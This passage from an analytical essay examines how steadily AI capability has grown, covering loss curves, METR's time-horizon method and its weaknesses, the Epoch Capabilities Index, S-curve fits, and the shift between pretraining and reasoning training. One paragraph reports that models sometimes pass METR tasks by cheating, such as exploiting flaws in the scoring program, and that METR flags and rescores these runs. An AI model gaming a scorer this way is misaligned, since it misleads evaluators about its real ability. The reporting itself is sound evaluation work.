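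Loss seems to predict some kinds of ability better than others. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan acknowledged an OpenAI finding that as models' loss falls, they can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning. This is to be expected, since loss measures immediate prediction, and it suggests that loss is a better guide to what a model can do without written reasoning than to what it can do with time to work.

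The table also contains some evidence for Pachocki's view. Among Anthropic's 2026 models, a lower loss went with a higher AECI, with one exception. An unreleased model from August had a lower loss (0.238) than Opus 5.5 but also a lower AECI (175.8). Opus 5.5 came out a month later, so sorting these two models by date, unlike sorting them by loss, puts them in the right order. With so few models, all from one company and a period of several months, it is impossible to separate the effect of loss from that of everything else that improved in the meantime.

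The gain in AECI for a given fall in loss has also varied. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, the AECI rose by 10.5 points with no change in loss. It rose by about 10 points for each 0.01 fall in loss from 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, and by about 6.6 from Fable 5 to the November model. According to 机器之心, METR found that the rise in OpenAI's ECI did not speed up nearly as much in 2026 as the fall in its loss.

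Some choices in pretraining can also raise the measured loss without making the finished model worse. Kaplan's examples include how developers shrink the adjustments to the model towards the end of training, and training objectives other than predicting the next token. He mentions them mainly to argue against using loss to limit development, but they also mean that two models with different losses could be equally capable.

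Equal steps in a capability score may not be equal increases in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. It compares loss to reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. The rates of exchange above are therefore meaningful only to the extent that an AECI point represents the same increase in capability across the scale. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is safer, because it depends only on the order of the scores. But benchmarks tend to consist of questions with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to train on with RL, so the AECI may understate how good GPT-4.5 was at tasks such as writing.

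### Why the two companies' curves differ

The losses in the table run from 0.876 to 0.904 for OpenAI's models and, if Claude 1 is included, from 0.225 to 0.313 for Anthropic's. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The lower numbers don't mean that Anthropic's models are three or four times better at prediction.

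A model's prediction error depends partly on the test text, because some text is easier to predict. The lowest achievable error is lower for repetitive code than for a novel. OpenAI tests on its own codebase, and Pachocki notes that this would be a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

The units matter because loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total error of 130 on a 600-character passage. A company that divides the passage into 130 tokens reports a loss of 1.00, while one that divides it into 110 reports 1.18 for an equally good prediction. If both companies divided the error by the text's length in bytes instead, they would each report about 0.31 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested this unit for comparisons between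 laboratories, as thezvi reports. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft also made a direct comparison by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokens. The loss was 0.819, which Suleyman places close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer, the method of dividing text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If it produces fewer tokens for the same code and OpenAI did not correct for this, the published figures understate the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and make the flat part of the curve look flatter than it was.

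Toby Ord suspects, as thezvi reports, that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. This matters because outsiders can compare only the shape. OpenAI's test set is so small that training on a few similar pieces of code would be enough to lower newer models' loss without any general improvement.

In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) accepts the curve and explains the bend by OpenAI's own history. gw argues that the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated research at once, beginning with a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, close to where the line bends. gw does not claim to have proved this, only that it is the explanation alternatives must improve on. If gw is right, the underlying pace was faster than the flat years suggest and slower than 2026 suggests. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the unreleased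 model of November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the rate before the bend and a third of the rate after it.

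## How steady capability gains have been

Premise (A) of the forecasters' argument is that language models' capability has risen along steady trends. The evidence comes mainly from METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both have risen a great deal since GPT-4, but not at a constant rate. In METR's data, the doubling time for recent years is less than half that for the whole period since 2019.

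### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's calculation has four steps, which METR set out in its 2025 paper:

1. It collects tasks with a clear test of success, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first set had 170. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the longest is to make a trading simulation run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours.
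2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long the successful ones took. If several people succeeded, it takes the geometric mean of their times. If nobody did, a researcher estimates the time.
3. It runs the model about eight times on each task and scores each run as a success or a failure.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

The curve is

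*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes, and its *β* was close to 1. The fitted chance of success is therefore about 80% on a 15-minute task, 33% on a two-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so 16 variants of one puzzle count as four tasks.

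The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page for new results, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

### The doubling time depends on the starting year

METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The 2025 paper gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the task set to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table gives the doubling times for three starting years. The last two columns use the new figures to give yearly growth and the time needed to get from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes to 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work.

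| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | Time to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 1.2 years |

All three lines are fitted to the same series, and a forecaster has no neutral way to choose between them. The line since 2024 is the steepest partly because it starts at the end of a nearly flat stretch. On the new tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o had reached only about 5 minutes by May 2024. With a doubling time of 196 days, it would have reached about 16. Someone who fitted a line to only those 14 months would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

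METR's first data covered only 2023 and 2024, and models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months. METR considered that estimate too fragile to extrapolate, so it wrote 66 very short tasks to measure models as old as GPT-2, and reported the longer trend.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR switched to a new set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

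*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, against about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of developers' compute and can no longer grow faster than the rest. This prediction is hard to test with METR's chart. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. Analysts who follow METR's fitting rule, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does, leave out models above that limit, so their fitted line ends where a slowdown would have to appear.

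Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

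### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* rests on a calculation like METR's, except that nobody times any people. Ho and colleagues used the same approach for their capability number. Each model gets one unknown number, its capability *C*, and each benchmark gets two, its difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

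and a program looks for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73% and one at 160 should score 88%. No model has to take every test. As long as some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, and the scale can continue after the old one has no room left for improvement.

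The size of a point is a convention, because doubling every capability and every difficulty while halving every slope would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI could have chosen a scale on which models gain 1.5 or 30 points a year.

On Epoch AI's capability scale, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up in April 2024. Since then the best score has risen by about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. At that earlier rate, the best score would have reached about 153 by September 2026 instead of 167.

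The rate of progress has been fairly constant since 2024. Epoch AI gets 14 points a year starting from September 2024, and the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to about 16 points a year. This is the best evidence for premise (A), although it covers less than three years of public models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's study of Anthropic, which also counted unreleased models, found that the recent pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times).

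### The case for a curve that flattens

Ge and colleagues argue that the data do not support exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and found that the curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed on 6 June 2025. METR's 2025 paper had also fitted an S-shaped curve, but to older data, and found that the inflection point lay far in the future.

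Ge and colleagues' curve followed the data more closely than METR's line, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. They concede that the comparison is not fair. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, so it fits the latest models best, since those have the longest horizons. METR minimised errors in the logarithm, so a 50% error for GPT-2 counts as much as a 50% error for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues also tested each curve on the same points they had used to fit it.

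An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at the inflection point. METR measured o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes and Grok 4, released in July, at 109, so a curve with its inflection point around then should level off at roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 on the same tasks within weeks of the last model in the data. That result is weak evidence against the curve because its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, but the simple S-curve failed within months, when Opus 4.6 reached 719. Even METR's lowest adjusted estimate for Opus 4.6, which leaves out every public task and corrects for noise in the human times, is 309 minutes, still above the predicted ceiling.

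Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which splits the horizon into two parts:

*h* = *γ*<sub>1</sub> × *b* × (1 + *γ*<sub>2</sub> × *r*)

Here *b* is the ability of the base model and *r* is what training in step-by-step reasoning adds, which is zero for models without it. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and *γ*<sub>1</sub> and *γ*<sub>2</sub> are constants that weight them. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then levels off.

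Both forecasts were too low up to that date. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025, so one more doubling by June 2026 would have given just under six hours. Opus 4.6 reached twice that in February, four months early. The predicted levelling off after July is harder to test, because METR's measurements are reliable only up to 16 hours. The ECI shows no sign of levelling off up to September.

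A theorem in the same paper formalizes Ge and colleagues' picture of successive S-curves. If a capability is the product of *k* technologies that mature one after another, its growth rate starts out proportional to *k* and falls by the same amount as each technology matures, until it reaches zero. Growth under this theorem can slow down but never speed up, so the theorem alone does not describe METR's series, which sped up after 2023. Ge and colleagues' fitted model can speed up, but only because it adds reasoning as a new technology partway through. The data therefore fit their picture if a new technology arrived around 2024, but do not show whether another will.

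METR rejects S-curves for a different reason. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. At a horizon of 30 minutes, an S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours is growing at 95% of its initial rate, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours at 99.95%. No measurement with an error of a factor of two could tell them apart. For the same reason, the data cannot rule out a ceiling, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They offer their model as a plausible alternative, not a refutation.

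### Errors at the top of the scale

METR has published most of the known criticisms of its own measure. The task set has few tasks as long as those the newest models can complete. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more, METR has timed people on only five of those, and no task takes longer than 30 hours. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that the selection of tasks alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from five research-engineering tasks, on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

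Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. METR is therefore more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the correction.

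A model's measured horizon can also fall when the model becomes more reliable on short tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

METR's 2025 paper found that horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%, but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 213 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) concluded that if a model can do a task half the time, a model 14 months later can do it 80% of the time. The gap between the two horizons has since widened. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, although noise in the human completion times probably makes the 80% figures too low.

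METR does not report a 99% horizon. In a list of limitations published nine months after the paper, it estimates that measuring one would require about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no scoring errors.

Models can also pass a task by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs, and reviewers then read them and correct the scores. How METR treats these runs can affect its estimate more than all other factors combined. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimate ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted them.

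These problems mostly affect the level of the horizon rather than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR similarly writes in its list that it cannot tell whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that the slope of the long-run trend was always the more important number.

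### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. To see how much this matters, METR rated its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a novel situation or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average was 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, so models may improve at a similar pace on real work, even if their success rates there are different. But METR couldn't test this on tasks as messy as a research paper, because it had none.

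Horizons also differ by subject. According to METR's list, they are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents got better at its own staff's research tasks between March and October. Their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Roughly fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, in line with METR's trend whether measured since 2019 or since 2023. But both horizons are far below the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February.

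Much of the gap may arise because METR's horizons are based on contractors' time, while OpenAI's estimates are presumably based on the time of people who know the work. When METR compared people fixing problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, twelve contractor hours would equal between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of an experienced employee's time, a range that includes OpenAI's figure for March.

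In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argues that the gap is real and growing. At 80% success, he says, OpenAI's horizon on internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart would predict. The rough fit supports this point. In it, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, because success on long tasks rose proportionately more than success on shorter ones. Both values are well below the length of the shortest tasks in OpenAI's figures, so they are weak evidence. Still, a manager who can only hand over work that succeeds 80% of the time may have seen little of the growth on METR's chart.

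### What an exponential means without a fixed unit

Moore's Law tracks the number of transistors on a chip. Transistors can be counted, the count for a given chip doesn't change, and the unit is the same whether a chip has 2,000 or 2 billion of them. AI capability has no such unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims such as "improving exponentially" need a scale on which each step is the same size, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming.

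The same progress can therefore look exponential or linear, depending on the unit. METR's formula treats the logarithm of the time horizon as ability, and this logarithm rises in a straight line when the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The ECI measures ability on a similar scale, so its rise of 15 points a year is compatible with METR's doublings.

Human time is a better unit than most because everyone understands that four hours of work is twice two hours, but equal multiples of it need not be equal steps for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 models to estimate how hard each of METR's tasks was for AI systems, and compared those estimates with the human times. Between 2 and 30 minutes the two were almost unrelated, so a task that took a person 30 minutes was barely harder for a model than one that took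 three. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly after May 2024. Part of the acceleration since 2024 may come from how easy gains were in this range, and not from faster progress.

An error in the human times leaves the doubling time unchanged if it multiplies every time by the same factor, but not if the factor changes with task length. METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which experienced engineers had guessed the times. The guesses were too low, especially for the easiest problems. Models released in 2024 had a doubling time of 104 days on METR's tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. The two results agree if the engineers' times are proportional to METR's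 raised to the power 1.5, so that a fourfold difference in METR's times is an eightfold difference in the engineers'. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a similar bias in METR's main data, which could arise if stronger people took on the harder tasks. METR also lists the possibility that guesses for the long tasks without human times are systematically off and distort the measured acceleration in 2025.

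*WeirdML Time Horizons* repeated METR's analysis on a different set of machine-learning tasks. It found a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's figure for the years since 2023, but estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 38 hours, compared with METR's 12. The similar rates are a good reason to think that the growth is not peculiar to METR's choice of tasks.

Moore's count of components was exact, but it did not measure how fast a program would run, as became clear when clock speeds stopped rising. METR's chart tries to measure something closer to usefulness, but its unit shifts when the tasks change. A forecast that a model will have a 50% chance of completing METR's 167-hour tasks by a given year is specific enough to be proved wrong. To check it, METR would need tasks of that length and people willing to spend a month on each.

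## Whether the next large gain has a known method

Language models improved throughout the period METR and Epoch AI measured, but the main source of improvement changed. Developers relied on larger pretraining runs until 2023 and on RL from 2024. In 2026 pretraining began to contribute heavily again, at least at OpenAI. These changes are the best available test of premise (3), that developers do not know which method will bring the next large gain, and of premise (B), that a steady trend can hold anyway. Some record exists of who expected each change and how early.

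### Larger runs, and the doubts of 2024

Until 2023, developers knew years ahead that they would make the next model by using the same method on a larger scale. Each main GPT model took roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Scaling laws also let OpenAI estimate GPT-4's loss beforehand.

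Most observers expected the next large gain to come from more pretraining. The journalist Timothy Lee wrote in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (December 2024) that after GPT-4's release, people widely assumed OpenAI would train a much larger and dramatically better GPT-5 within a couple of years. Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China were largely based on the assumption that more pretraining was the path to more capable systems.

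In a 2023 interview, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the supply of training text was still quite good, with "still lots to go". In December 2024, after leaving the company, he told the machine learning conference NeurIPS that pretraining "as we know it" would end because developers had run out of internet text. In Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, a podcast transcript from that month, Lambert, who leads later-stage training at the Allen Institute for AI, stresses the words "as we know it". He takes Sutskever to mean the end of the easy growth that came from training models on more of the internet. Even so, one of the best-informed people in the field had changed his outlook within two years.

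By then Bloomberg and the technology news site The Information had reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with recent large runs. OpenAI's model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Anthropic had promised a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024, then removed the date from its website. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, disputed the reports. It said Opus had performed as the scaling laws implied, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That would make commercial sense, since output from Anthropic's previous Opus model cost customers five times as much as output from Sonnet. Lee thought both accounts could be true. OpenAI was already selling a $200-a-month subscription for its best reasoning model, so a company with a dramatically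 better large model could have found buyers for it.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it disappointed many people. It predicted text better than any of the company's earlier models, which mattered to the people who built it. In a discussion excerpted on the web page *GPT 4.5*, one of them joked that "a model is its monorepo loss", meaning its error in predicting OpenAI's own code. But Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

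### Reasoning models

When the bad reports appeared, OpenAI was already selling the replacement, its first reasoning models, which it had released in September 2024. The ideas behind these models were older. In early 2022, Google researchers showed that large models answered better when prompted with examples of step-by-step working. The same year, a group from Stanford and Google trained a model on its own written reasoning, keeping the attempts that led to correct answers. OpenAI traces its reasoning models to GPT-4's skill at step-by-step working, so its researchers had a direction by GPT-4's release in March 2023, if not earlier. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve school mathematics problems.

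The outline of the method had therefore been public for more than two years, and at least one developer had been pursuing it for about eighteen months. It was much less clear how much the method would improve models. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, while models without this training have gained only 6. The timing of the acceleration only roughly matches the release of reasoning models. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was public, and a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons to October. Estimates of when a trend changed are imprecise, but some of the speed-up may have had another cause.

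GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, breaking the pattern of ever-larger GPT models. One reason was a shortage of chips. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and You puts the newer H100 at about three times the speed. A run a hundred times larger over the same period would have needed more than 800,000 H100s. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, many of which were running models for users. He also points out that a hundredfold increase every two years requires ten times the capacity each year. This calculation was possible in 2023 and would have predicted the pause better than the scaling laws did.

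The other reason was that reasoning training offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost of a larger pretraining run. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in 2025 that pretraining was not dead but was waiting for reasoning "to catch up to log-linear returns". Log-linear means that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to a model's score. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reasoning training. Raising reasoning training to 10 units takes the total from 101 to 110, and raising it to 100 takes the total to 200. The next tenfold increase takes the total to 1,100, adding as much compute as nine of the original pretraining runs. Epoch AI's researchers thought in 2025 that reasoning training could sustain its rate of growth for little more than a year.

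### The return of pretraining

Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss in OpenAI's published figures began to fall much faster in February 2026. thezvi identifies GPT-5.3 as the first model on the steeper part of the curve.

Some outsiders had expected pretraining to recover. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he had been telling readers for a year that pretraining was merely boring, while attention went to RL. McGrew had said much the same, and Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to need more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. The Information reported that Google's Gemini 3 owed its strength to better pretraining, an area in which OpenAI had struggled. Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, about three months before the bend in OpenAI's curve. But none of these people had estimated the size of the gain, and You did not expect a pretraining run of 10<sup>27</sup>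 FLOP until 2027.

If OpenAI is right that long-term investment explains most of the acceleration, its staff knew well in advance what they were trying, but they probably didn't know that their models' loss would start falling seven times as fast.

### New designs or existing methods

Sutskever now describes the years from 2012 to 2020 as an "age of research" and those from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He thinks the scale has become so large that the field must return to research, this time with big computers. He also thinks models generalise far worse than people do, so a system with excellent test scores still makes mistakes a competent person would not.

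Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025, holds that scaling language models will not be enough to reach human-level AI. He objects to both what they learn from and what they predict. A language model has to assign a probability to every possible next token. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns its input into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, which lets it ignore details that do not matter. He wants to combine this with a system that acts, observes the results and learns from them. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a robot that used Meta's version of JEPA to move unfamiliar objects on command.

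The strongest argument for a different design is that present systems need so much experience. A learner driver in Florida must log 50 supervised hours, or roughly 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. The software in Waymo's driverless cars has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. A "world model", a system that has learned how actions lead to consequences, might let a machine learn from less experience by trying things out internally.

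LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, to pursue this, and other researchers have also left leading AI companies to work on alternatives. Most of their startups focus on world models or RL, and at least one will not disclose its approach. Large developers are also hedging. For example, Google DeepMind announced plans for large world models at the start of 2025. However, Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and calls the doubt mostly a hunch. LeCun's claim is about human-level AI, so he could be right even if language models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index for several more years.

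OpenAI's Pachocki takes nearly the opposite view, that surprising new abilities appear mainly through better pretraining. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes an RL training recipe that sustained long, log-linear improvement. This is a company's account of its own product, but such evidence would help a developer plan, because it offers a known method with a measured gain from each increase in compute. The cost still rises as described above, so the recipe can keep working long after it has become expensive.

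### How soon a new method might arrive

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms addresses people who agree with LeCun. He supposes that human-level AI needs an invention as important as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models, and estimates how long that invention would take to arrive. Lacking better information, he uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait is nine years, with a 25% chance of three or less. If the missing invention is as big as deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance of about five or less.

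The percentages follow from one assumption, that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval between two inventions. Call the time since the last one *a*. The next one comes within *t* years only if more than *a*/(*a* + *t*) of the interval has already passed. If every fraction is equally likely, the chance of that is

1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*) = *t*/(*a* + *t*)

With *a* = 9 and *t* = 3, this is 3/12, or 25%.

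| Years from now | Chance of an invention like the transformer (*a* = 9) | Chance of one like deep learning (*a* = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 9 | 50% | 36% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 27 | 75% | 63% |

The estimate depends on which invention a forecaster counts from. With *a* = 2, the chance of a comparable invention within three years is 60% counting from reasoning models in 2024, which Alexander also lists as a landmark, and about 4% counting from the first neural networks in the late 1950s. Choosing a starting point requires knowing how large the missing invention is, which the sceptics and their opponents disagree about. If human-level AI needed two independent inventions on the scale of the transformer, the chance of having both in three years would be about 6%.

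Alexander's list can also be used to check the rule. It has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, a neural network with more than one layer of adjustable connections, and the deep learning of 2010. Someone who applied the formula in 1976, with *a* = 9, would have given a 25% chance of the next landmark by 1979 and a 50% chance by 1985. The formula gives a 21% chance of a wait lasting until 2010 or later, so the gap does not refute it. The gap does illustrate that the formula allows for very long waits, which are likely enough to make the average wait infinite.

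The formula also leaves out what is known about AI research. Alexander thinks this makes its estimate of the wait too long, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace, so he treats the estimate as an upper bound. But he also argues that companies will not risk pursuing new paradigms while adding compute still improves language models. If so, many of those researchers are not looking for a breakthrough like the transformer, and the upper bound is less reliable than he suggests.

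Many years can pass between the invention of a method and its benefits. Frank Rosenblatt built his perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks, in the late 1950s, but by 1971 most of the field had turned to hand-written rules. Alexander replies that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent mostly on scaling up, and that developers now have the chips to scale a new design immediately. That seems right for a design that works. But LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022, and it did not become a rival to language models while he was at Meta, despite the company's computing budget.

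Alexander also argues that a new method would carry on from where the old one stopped, and this argument does not depend on the formula. He expects the switch to take only a few months because the leading companies already have ideas to try. Events in 2024 support him on the delay, since reasoning models were out before the press reported that pretraining had disappointed. They support him less on the pace, because capability then rose nearly twice as fast as before. Since a new method can change the rate that much, the next one could presumably also slow progress by a similar factor.

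### Why the total can be smooth

Chip density rose steadily even though the methods behind it kept changing and often arrived late. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander describes a trend that stopped. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, and each levelled off before the next took over. Ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, nobody wanted to pay for a successor, and the record has stood since. For most of that history, the curve looked much like one that would keep rising.

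Such a sum is smoother when it has many small parts. If improvements of equal size arrive independently at an average of *n* a year, the yearly total typically varies by about 1/√*n* of its average. That is 10% with 100 improvements a year, 50% with four, and 100% with one.

Some AI progress consists of many small improvements. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain of about 44-fold, nearly a doubling every year, came from many adjustments to things such as network design, filtering and training schedules. Their largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup>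 FLOP, millions of times less than a leading model, so the split between text and recipes may be different at full size. The move to reasoning models, by contrast, was a single change large enough to show up in every chart.

Developers can also keep overall progress steadier by moving compute to whichever method gives the largest gains at the time. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it put its limited chips into reasoning instead of a larger pretraining run. IT之家 reports Kaplan's warning that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to rely more on RL, which assumes they can move compute in the same way. Competition also helps, because a chart of the best available model rises as long as one company is doing well. Google's progress in pretraining could therefore make up for OpenAI's trouble in late 2025. But the companies share ideas, staff and suppliers, and all three leading developers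 reportedly had disappointing runs at about the same time in 2024.

Moving compute works only if a second method is ready, and there are very few cases from which to judge how often one is. Reasoning models were ready when larger pretraining runs disappointed. One could also count 2026, when pretraining sped up about as RL was due to become expensive, though nobody has shown that RL had slowed. Two successes out of two are weak evidence, because a run of two would happen a quarter of the time if the chance of having a replacement ready were only one in two, and a ninth of the time if it were one in three. Premise (B) is true in that a trend has held through at least one change that few people outside the laboratories foresaw, but this doesn't show how reliably it will do so again.

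### Methods without a known yield

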